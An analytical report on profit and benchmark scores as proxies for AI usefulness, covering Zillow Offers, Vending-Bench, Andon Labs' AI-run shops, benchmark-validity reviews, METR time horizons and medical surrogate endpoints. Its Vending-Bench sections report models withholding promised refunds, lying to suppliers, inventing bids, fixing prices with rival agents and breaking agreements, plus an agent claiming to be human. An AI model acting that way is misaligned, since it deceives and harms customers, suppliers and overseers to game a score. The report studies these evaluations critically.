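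Profit works best as a measure when one system's decisions account for most of the result. Klarna's accounts were a poor measure of its assistant because credit losses and share-based pay were so much larger than the assistant's effect. Zillow Offers and Vending-Bench come closer to meeting this condition. Zillow bought thousands of homes at prices that its software helped to set, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. In Vending-Bench, language models ran simulated vending machines, and some of the most profitable ones lied to suppliers and failed to pay refunds they had promised.

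### How accurate estimates can lose money

Zillow runs a US property website known for the Zestimate, a software estimate of what a home would sell for. The usual measure of its accuracy is the median error, the middle value of the percentage gaps between estimates and sale prices. If the median error is 5%, half of the estimates are within 5% of the sale price. The median error doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, or how far off the worst ones were.

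That is good enough for an owner who is curious about a home's value, but not for a company that wants to buy the home. Zillow bought homes directly from owners through a programme called Zillow Offers, then renovated and resold them. It based its offers partly on such estimates.

Suppose 1,000 homes are each worth $300,000, and the company's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low. The company offers what it estimates. The owners know what their homes are worth and sell only if the offer is too high.

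| | Estimate 5% too high | Estimate 5% too low | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Offer | $315,000 | $285,000 | $300,000 on average |
| Owners who sell | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Company's loss | $7.5 million | $0 | $7.5 million |

The average error is zero, but the company overpays by 5% for every home it buys. Economists call this adverse selection.

Real owners are less certain of the value, and some will take a low offer to sell quickly. If a share *a* of owners accept the high offers and a share *b* accept the low ones, then:

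average overpayment = 5% × (a − b) / (a + b)

With 60% and 20%, the company overpays by 2.5% on average. Real errors also vary in size. If they follow a normal distribution with a median error of 5%, and owners accept every offer above the true value, the average overpayment is about 5.9%.

The company can protect itself by offering less than the estimate. In the table, a discount of 4.8% would bring the high offers down to $300,000. But owners who know the value would then have no reason to accept, unless they were willing to pay for a fast and certain sale. The business therefore depends on both the estimates and how much owners value convenience. The company should also test accuracy separately on the homes it bought, since the average error across all homes can be zero while the company loses money on each purchase.

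### Zillow's losses in 2021

On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers. Zillow Group (2021) reported that the company wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. RISMedia (2021) reported that the company held about 9,800 homes and had 8,200 under contract. Zillow also planned to cut a quarter of its staff.

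Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021), so the write-down comes to about $31,000 per home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. The write-down per home was roughly 8% of that average asking price, although the homes for sale may not have been typical of those Zillow bought that quarter. Some reports give larger totals. For example, Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* gives a $421 million pre-tax loss for the whole Zillow Offers segment, not just the write-down.

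Adverse selection could produce a loss of that size, but probably not suddenly, because it would also have affected earlier purchases and Zillow could have learned to make lower offers. Three other explanations could account for the timing.

The first is the housing market. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Ali Wolf, an economist quoted by Builder, said "COVID broke our models" and it was no big surprise they struggled.

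A change in the market is especially dangerous because it affects every home at once. If the errors on 10,000 homes are independent, most of them cancel out, and an error of 7% on a typical home becomes an error of about 0.07% on the total. But if the whole market ends up 5% below the forecast, the errors don't cancel out, and the loss on 9,800 homes worth $400,000 each would be $196 million. A median error calculated during a steady market doesn't measure this risk.

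The second explanation, which the company gave at first, is a shortage of workers to renovate the homes. Krechevsky (2021), in *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, reports that revenue from homes was $1.2 billion instead of the expected $1.45 billion, mainly because Zillow couldn't renovate and resell them fast enough. The shortage explains the missing revenue better than it explains the write-down, which Zillow attributed to the prices it had paid. Delays still made the problem worse, because the longer a home takes to resell, the further ahead the company has to forecast its price.

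The third explanation is Zillow's own buying policy. Zillow chose how far its offers should depart from its estimates and how many homes to buy. It chose to buy many when prices were hard to predict, and in the third quarter it sold only 3,032 homes, fewer than one for every three it bought. A high acceptance rate can also be a sign that offers are too generous.

Overpayment is the best-supported cause of the loss, and the shortage of workers probably added to it. It is less clear how much of the overpayment came from bad forecasts and how much from a decision to bid high. Separating the two causes would require each home's estimate, offer and resale price.

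A business can be profitable on average and still be too risky to run. Risk was one of Zillow's reasons for closing the programme, along with the size of the average error. In a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company said that consistent profits would require a larger scale, which would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile.

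Profit did expose the failure. Revenue would have been much more misleading, since Zillow Offers took in $1.17 billion that quarter, up from $186 million a year earlier. But the loss appeared in the accounts only after Zillow had bought the homes.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Profit is a more direct measure when an AI agent makes nearly all of a business's decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine to test their long-term coherence, the ability to keep making sensible decisions over time. Each task was easy, but the models' performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on.

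The current version, Vending-Bench 2, gives the agent $500 and a simulated year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, keep the machine stocked, set prices and answer complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries are late or never come. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs:

final balance = $500 + sales − purchases − fees − refunds

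If the agent doesn't pay a refund, its score is higher by the full amount of the refund, unless it loses sales as a result before the year ends. In a separate version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best score in September 2026, $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, is about a quarter of that. This suggests that models have a lot of room to improve, but the $63,000 is an estimate, not a result that people achieved.

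### How Claude Opus 4.6 made its money

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,018, 46% more than the previous record of $5,478, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs also examined how it made the money. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) summarises the findings.

When a simulated customer complained about an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 promised a $3.50 refund, then decided not to send it because "every dollar counts". Its year-end review listed "refund avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

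Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, when it was also buying from others. The supplier cut its price by 40%. Opus 4.6 also cited low offers from competing suppliers, but the simulation's records contain no such offers.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded three rival models to charge the same prices, $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When one rival ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Opus 4.6 also directed competitors to expensive suppliers while keeping the good ones to itself.

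Selling scarce goods at a high price is ordinary business, but lying to a supplier about exclusivity is not, and price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States and many other countries. The final balance counts profit from all three the same. Andon Labs, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, attributed the record to better negotiation, better pricing and a good network of suppliers. But some of that negotiation consisted of false claims, and the score doesn't distinguish discounts obtained by lying from those obtained by skill.

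Some of this behaviour may come from the instruction to "do whatever it takes" to finish the year with as much money as possible. A person given the same instruction in a board game might reasonably bluff, and Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", which suggests it treated the task as a simulation. So the results are weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

The instructions don't fully explain the model's behavior, though. They contained no request to lie or fix prices, and other models given the same goal behaved differently. Employers also set their staff ambitious targets without expecting them to break the law.

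### Newer models and their conduct

Andon Labs has since tested several newer models. The table compares their results with the behaviour Andon Labs reported. Exact balances come from the company's website and its report on Opus 4.6.

| Model | Financial result | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Similar deception and price cartels |
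| GPT-5.5 | Behind Opus 4.7 alone, ahead of it in the Arena | Never accepted an offer to fix prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices less often, with no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7, and last of three in the Arena | Lied to a supplier, proposed price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals |

Misconduct was not the key to a high score in the Arena. Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 behaved better than Fable 5 did. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 there, with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "clean tactics". Altman had an obvious interest in the result, but his description is consistent with Andon Labs' later finding that GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel.

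Most of the failures described in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) have little to do with honesty, although its subtitle, "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", could suggest that honesty cost the model money. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also paid suppliers about twice as much and often left its machine almost empty. In the Arena, it kept the price of a Coke well above its competitors' even when sales stopped.

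Although Opus 4.8 behaved better, it still joined price agreements, and in one of them it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. When it turned down a dishonest plan, its reasoning was mostly about the risk of a penalty, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had mentioned ethics. An agent that avoids misconduct only for fear of a penalty may behave worse when it expects nobody to notice.

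Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that a model's stated principles can reveal little about its behavior. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference that large would arise about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form them.

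Opus 5, released in July 2026, earned slightly more than Opus 4.7. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to the article, a simulation can't prove how the model would act in a real company.

Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is far too small to mean much, since Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives Opus 5's result a margin of about $2,100 either way. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 is better evidence of a difference. But the leaderboard ranks models only by money, so a buyer can't tell from Astra's first place whether the model paid its refunds.

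### Project Vend and the newsroom machine

Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an agent with real customers in the first phase of *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025). Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The shop lost money. Its agent, Claudius, could find suppliers and handle requests, but its mistakes added up. It let employees talk it into steep discounts and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

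The second phase went better. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) explains that Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone. The old model might also have done better with the new tools.

Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a similar machine in their newsroom into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism lists a PlayStation 5, wine and live fish among the products involved. The reporters were trying to make it fail, so the result is a poor estimate of what ordinary customers would do, although real shops also have to deal with people who try to get things for free.

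Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines with more than 500 users. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, about $2,000 each. The report points out that this is sales, not profit, which matters for agents that give large discounts. A machine that sells a $10 item for $5 adds $5 to its sales but may lose money on it.

### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

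In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was instructed to turn a profit while spending less than $100,000. Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired two people, but forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day. It also didn't tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) adds that Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles and told callers it had ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell.

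The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the three-year lease. If the goods cost half their sale price, the shop has to sell $15,000 worth a month to cover the rent, before wages. The founders said they did not expect it to be lucrative. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) relayed a claim in late April that the shop was profitable, but by September a Slashdot headline described it as having no customers and losing money fast.

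Early reports about the company's café in Stockholm were also too optimistic. The café opened on 18 April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which used Gemini. About four weeks later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that the café had lost 6,000 (currency not stated) over a few months. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5.

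Petersson thought GPT-5.5 was doing better, but he acknowledged that the comparison was difficult. Newspapers had written about the opening, so Gemini faced unusual demand that GPT-5.5 did not. Petersson's chart also leaves out fixed costs, and the café's total was still negative after the change.

The two models made different mistakes with customers. Gemini agreed to a 99% discount when someone asked. GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate, but it refused to give a free item to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers. That might have been a good deal, although nobody knows how many of the followers would have come.

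GPT-5.5 also made an error that resembles Zillow's selection problem. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it concluded that they were the best hours because the café had no sales at other times, when it had always been closed. The sales records covered only the chosen hours, just as a home buyer's losses depend only on the offers that owners accept.

### What simulated profit predicted

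Agents in the real shops could handle many of the separate tasks in a business, such as finding suppliers, ordering goods and setting prices, as they had in the simulation. As results in the simulation improved, there was some progress outside it too. Petersson says the real vending machines barely worked at first, became workable about six months later, and eventually seemed too easy to run.

The simulation was much less useful for predicting whether a business would make money. Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in the simulation, but the Claude-run shop in San Francisco lost money. The comparison is indirect because the shop used a different model, paid rent and wages, and sold candles and art prints instead of snacks. Still, it shows that a high score for one kind of business is weak evidence of success in another.

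The clearest difference was how agents treated customers. They withheld small refunds they owed in the simulation but gave away too much in several of the real shops. Simulated customers complain, but they don't press for discounts as persistently as office workers or reporters do, so an agent that is tough on a simulated customer like Bonnie may still give a 99% discount to a real one who asks.

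Misconduct in a simulation may also fail to predict misconduct in real use. Fable 5 considered withholding a customer's refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that believes it is dealing with a real person may behave better, or it may behave the same way and be more careful about what it writes down.

Real shops avoid this problem but provide only one case each. Andon Labs has therefore copied the history of a real business into a simulation and continued from there many times. In one test, it repeated a request to an AI-run radio station for a song closely associated with Nazi marches. Over 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never. Petersson says this method makes models much less aware that they are in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. Customers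 are still simulated after the copy, so the method is better for testing a single decision than for forecasting a year's profit.

### Other people's costs, the law and the time limit

A business's profit includes only its own gains and losses. Suppose several vending machine operators together sell 1,000 bottles of water at $2.00 each, and each bottle costs them $1.00. They agree to charge $2.50, and sales fall to 900. Their combined profit rises from $1,000 to $1,350, which an evaluator who looks only at profit would count as a 35% improvement. But customers pay $450 more for the bottles they still buy, and lose roughly another $25 in value on the 100 bottles they no longer buy. The operators gain $350 and the customers lose about $475, so the two groups together are about $125 worse off.

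The same omission can make a business look worse for society than it is. When Zillow overpaid for a home, the seller kept the difference, so much of the company's loss was a transfer to homeowners rather than waste. However, many employees also lost their jobs when the programme failed.

Illegal conduct reduces profit only if it is caught and the penalty exceeds the gain. If an illegal agreement earns $10,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine, the expected fine is $5,000, so the agreement still has an expected profit of $5,000. In a simulation with no regulator, the chance of a fine is zero. Adding fines would make the score more realistic, but it would also teach an agent to weigh the fine against the gain. Most companies would want a rule against price-fixing that applies however large the profit.

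An evaluator can apply such a rule by examining the agent's actions as well as its balance. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another business benchmark, observes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded. It cites newer tests that trace gains and losses to individual actions. With a record of each action's gains and losses, an evaluator could subtract the refunds an agent kept or reject any run in which it fixed prices.

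Because the simulation has a time limit, refusing a refund can also raise the score even if it loses the business money in the long run. Suppose the agent refuses a customer a $3.50 refund, and the customer, from whom the machine would have earned $1 a month, stops buying. With two months left in the simulation, the refusal raises the final balance by $1.50. Over twelve months, it would cost the business $8.50, but the simulation ends before most of those sales are lost.

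A longer test would catch more of these losses, but an agent in a real business may be running on a different model before it is clear whether its earlier decisions were profitable. Andon Labs replaced the café's model within a few months, while the shop in San Francisco has a three-year lease.

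## Why benchmark scores are taken for success, and how to test a proxy

Most people who build or buy AI systems have to choose before they can see the result they care about. A benchmark score is available on the day a model comes out.

### Why people rely on scores

In *Tool School*, Stulberg and Khandelwal count about 40 models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in 14 months, each with a table of benchmark results. That is a new model every week or two. By the time a study has followed patients or customers for a year, the developer will usually have replaced the model being studied.

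Scores are also easy to produce and compare. In argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht describes how good intentions lead to them. People make an evaluation numerical so that it will be fair to everyone, and they take an average so that it will cover many situations. Once they announce the number, developers start to optimise it. Recht adds that machine learning has no foundation beyond evaluation, because researchers persuade one another by showing that a method works on shared data.

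A test's name can suggest more than the test measures. Anthropic's launch tables have listed GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as "graduate-level reasoning". A high score is good evidence that a model can answer hard four-option science questions. But graduate students also have to choose questions worth asking and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and the test doesn't measure either skill.

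Money and attention follow benchmark scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a poor result on a speech benchmark in 1987 to a long decline in AI funding, and a very good result on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 to the recovery. Developers today therefore have a strong reason to work on the benchmarks they will report when they launch a model. Raising those scores is also the easier job, since the field knows much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models, according to Lambert (2026) in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*.

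Most of this evidence is testimony from people in the field. It shows that the incentives exist, but not how much each one matters.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The evidence on the benchmarks themselves is better. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers justify benchmarks for language models. (Andrew Bean also led the British chatbot experiment.) The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

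The experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its creators concluded.

| Fault | Share of benchmarks | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of the quality being measured | 22% | Define it, including what it leaves out |
| Answers required in a special format | 21% | Test separately whether the model can produce the format |
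| Tasks chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39% | Sample tasks that represent the whole field |
| Tasks taken at least partly from existing benchmarks | 43% | Report what the old data did well and badly |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84% | Report both, and justify the sample size |
| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 47% | Explain why the tasks and scoring fit the claim |

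The other two recommendations are to check whether models have already seen the questions and to analyse the errors they make. For example, if a model fails a reasoning test mostly because it puts its answer in the wrong place, the test is partly measuring something other than reasoning.

Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 48% measured a quality whose definition is contested, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks measured a quality with a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

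Convenient tasks can mislead in ways that are hard to see from the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

The lack of statistics matters most when models are close. Suppose model A leads model B by 2 percentage points on a 500-question test. Of the 60 questions that only one of them answered correctly, A got 35 and B got 25. Two equally good models that differed on 60 questions would show a gap at least this large about one time in four. Five out of six benchmarks in the review provided no such information.

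The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same article, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, which for a yes-or-no question means agreeing about 76% of the time. The automatic screening had an F1 of 84% on a check of 50 articles, so its recall could be as low as 72% and it may have discarded many relevant benchmarks. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that now appear in launch tables. Even with these limitations, the true share using statistics, reported as 16%, is unlikely to be a majority.

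Few of these faults make a benchmark useless. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. They object to reading its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

### Two pictures of paid work

Benchmarks that use real work can still give very different impressions of how well AI does it. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, which covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering drawing. Other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

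A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

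| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One well-specified task | A whole freelance project |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, audio, 3D models, designs, software |
| Judge | Expert in the occupation | Evaluator taking the client's view |
| Success | As good as or better than the professional's work | Acceptable to a client in place of the freelancer's work |
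| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Depending on which number they had seen, someone might have expected AI to take over half of office work or dismissed it. But the two benchmarks have fairly similar standards of success, since both compare the AI's work with a professional's. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one request, while the Remote Labor Index has many long projects in formats that the models of 2025 handled badly. Neither benchmark includes the conversation in which a client explains what they want.

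The 2.5% is 6 projects out of 240, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. GDPval's judgements are uncertain because two experts who compared the same pair of results agreed only 71% of the time.

Scores on GDPval then rose quickly. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.75%, or nine projects. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures don't show what AI can do in late 2026, but they do show that progress on one measure of paid work can be a poor guide to progress on another. An employer deciding what to delegate would learn more from results on tasks like its own than from either total score.

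### When rankings carry over

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine describes them as fundamentally broken but not unfixable. Hardt defends them because rankings can carry over to new conditions even when scores do not.

The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers had compared methods on the same test photographs for years, and many suspected that the winners were just well adapted to those photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

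But the order of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old photographs corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had simply adapted their methods to the old test, later models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old. Engstrom and colleagues later found that most of the fall came from how the new photographs were chosen, which had made them somewhat harder. Correcting for this reduced the average gap from about 12 points to about 4.

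Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further with ImageNot, a data set similar in size to ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. When they trained the well-known models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Language models are harder to rank because each developer trains on different data, and some of it resembles the tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) therefore gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. Rankings on different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. These rankings are useful for deciding which model to build on, but a customer who will use the model as sold needs to know how it ranks without the extra training.

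All these results compare one test with another. In the ImageNet studies, the tests even share a task, naming what is in a photograph. These results don't show that models would rank the same way on an outcome as they do on a test, and the sepsis alerts give reason to doubt that they would.

A buyer also can't tell from a ranking whether the best system is good enough. Manus came first on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, but a client who gave it a project would almost certainly still have had to hire a freelancer.

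### Work that is hard to score

Automatic scoring favours work with a clear right answer. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks behind its time horizons differ from real work. The tasks had to be automatically scorable, which limits how open-ended they can be. They involved no other agents, rarely required the model to economise on a scarce resource, and rarely punished mistakes.

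Those tasks have also become too easy. METR wrote in January 2026 that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Estimates for those models are therefore very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs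 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The difference may partly reflect how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so the abilities that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to improve. A benchmark of such tasks will overstate progress in the rest of the job.

Figures from inside a company point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' own tasks without help.

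| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours on METR's own tasks, counting cheating as failure. The June and October figures are for different models, and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths in the table. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap of about five times to those differences alone.

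Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He seems right about how much AI can do, but whether the trends also overstate the speed of improvement depends on how much reliability one requires. In the same calculation, the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are a long extrapolation from tasks of two hours or more, but they agree with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon grew slowly. Agents also improved unevenly across task types, succeeding at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for OpenAI's serving systems.

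### How medicine tests a stand-in

Medical researchers have long faced the same choice between a quick measure and a slow outcome. They call the quick measure a surrogate endpoint, as when they track blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes. They learned from a famous failure that a surrogate can predict the outcome well and still lead them to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Patients first took a drug, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main comparison, so the drugs had already worked as judged by the surrogate measure, extra heartbeats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs,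 encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

Ross Prentice had set out in 1989 what a surrogate would need to avoid this. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment:

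P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The surrogate must also correlate with the outcome, so P(T | S) has to differ from P(T). The first requirement is stricter because it means that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome runs through the surrogate.

In the invented example in the table, both drugs suppress extra beats equally well, but the second also harms the heart in another way, which raises every patient's risk by 5 percentage points.

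| | Placebo | First drug | Second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with extra beats suppressed | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Deaths among those patients | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Deaths among the others | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Deaths overall | 5.2% | 2.8% | 7.8% |

In every column, the risk of death is 4 percentage points lower for patients with suppressed beats, so the correlation is equally strong. The first drug meets Prentice's condition and saves lives. The second does neither, because patients with suppressed beats have a 7% risk of death on the drug and a 2% risk on the placebo.

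The same test works for AI if the "treatment" is a change of system. In METR's maintainer study, maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, all of which had passed the projects' tests, but only about 40% of the models' passing fixes (23 / 58). Acceptance therefore varied widely with who wrote the code, even among passing fixes, so test results are a poor surrogate for acceptance when comparing models with people. They might be a better one for comparing two versions of the same model, if maintainers accepted the same share of each version's passing fixes.

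Prentice's condition is hard to satisfy exactly, and no study can prove it. A small study may not detect the difference between 2% and 7%. Patients whose surrogate improves on a drug may also differ from those who improve without it, so a comparison between these groups isn't randomised, even if it looks fair. Statisticians therefore often check across many trials whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. That evidence applies best to similar treatments. A surrogate that worked for ten drugs can fail for an eleventh that acts differently, and a benchmark that predicted usefulness for one generation of models can likewise fail for the next.

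### Breast screening: cancers found and cancers missed

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers checked an AI system's proxy against something closer to the goal. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

In the early results, screening found 29% more cancers per woman in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. But finding more cancers is only a proxy for helping patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a woman who has one found may undergo unnecessary surgery.

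The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and they include some that the radiologists missed. Counting interval cancers required two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women joined.

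| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided beforehand to count an increase of up to 20% as no worse, and the result met that standard. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI can take over much of the reading without many more missed cancers, but weak evidence that it reduces them.

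The proxy correctly predicted a benefit but exaggerated it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The rest of the increase probably came from tumours that the next screening would have found, tumours that would never have caused symptoms, and chance. The trial can't separate these, but 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, which makes it less likely that most were harmless.

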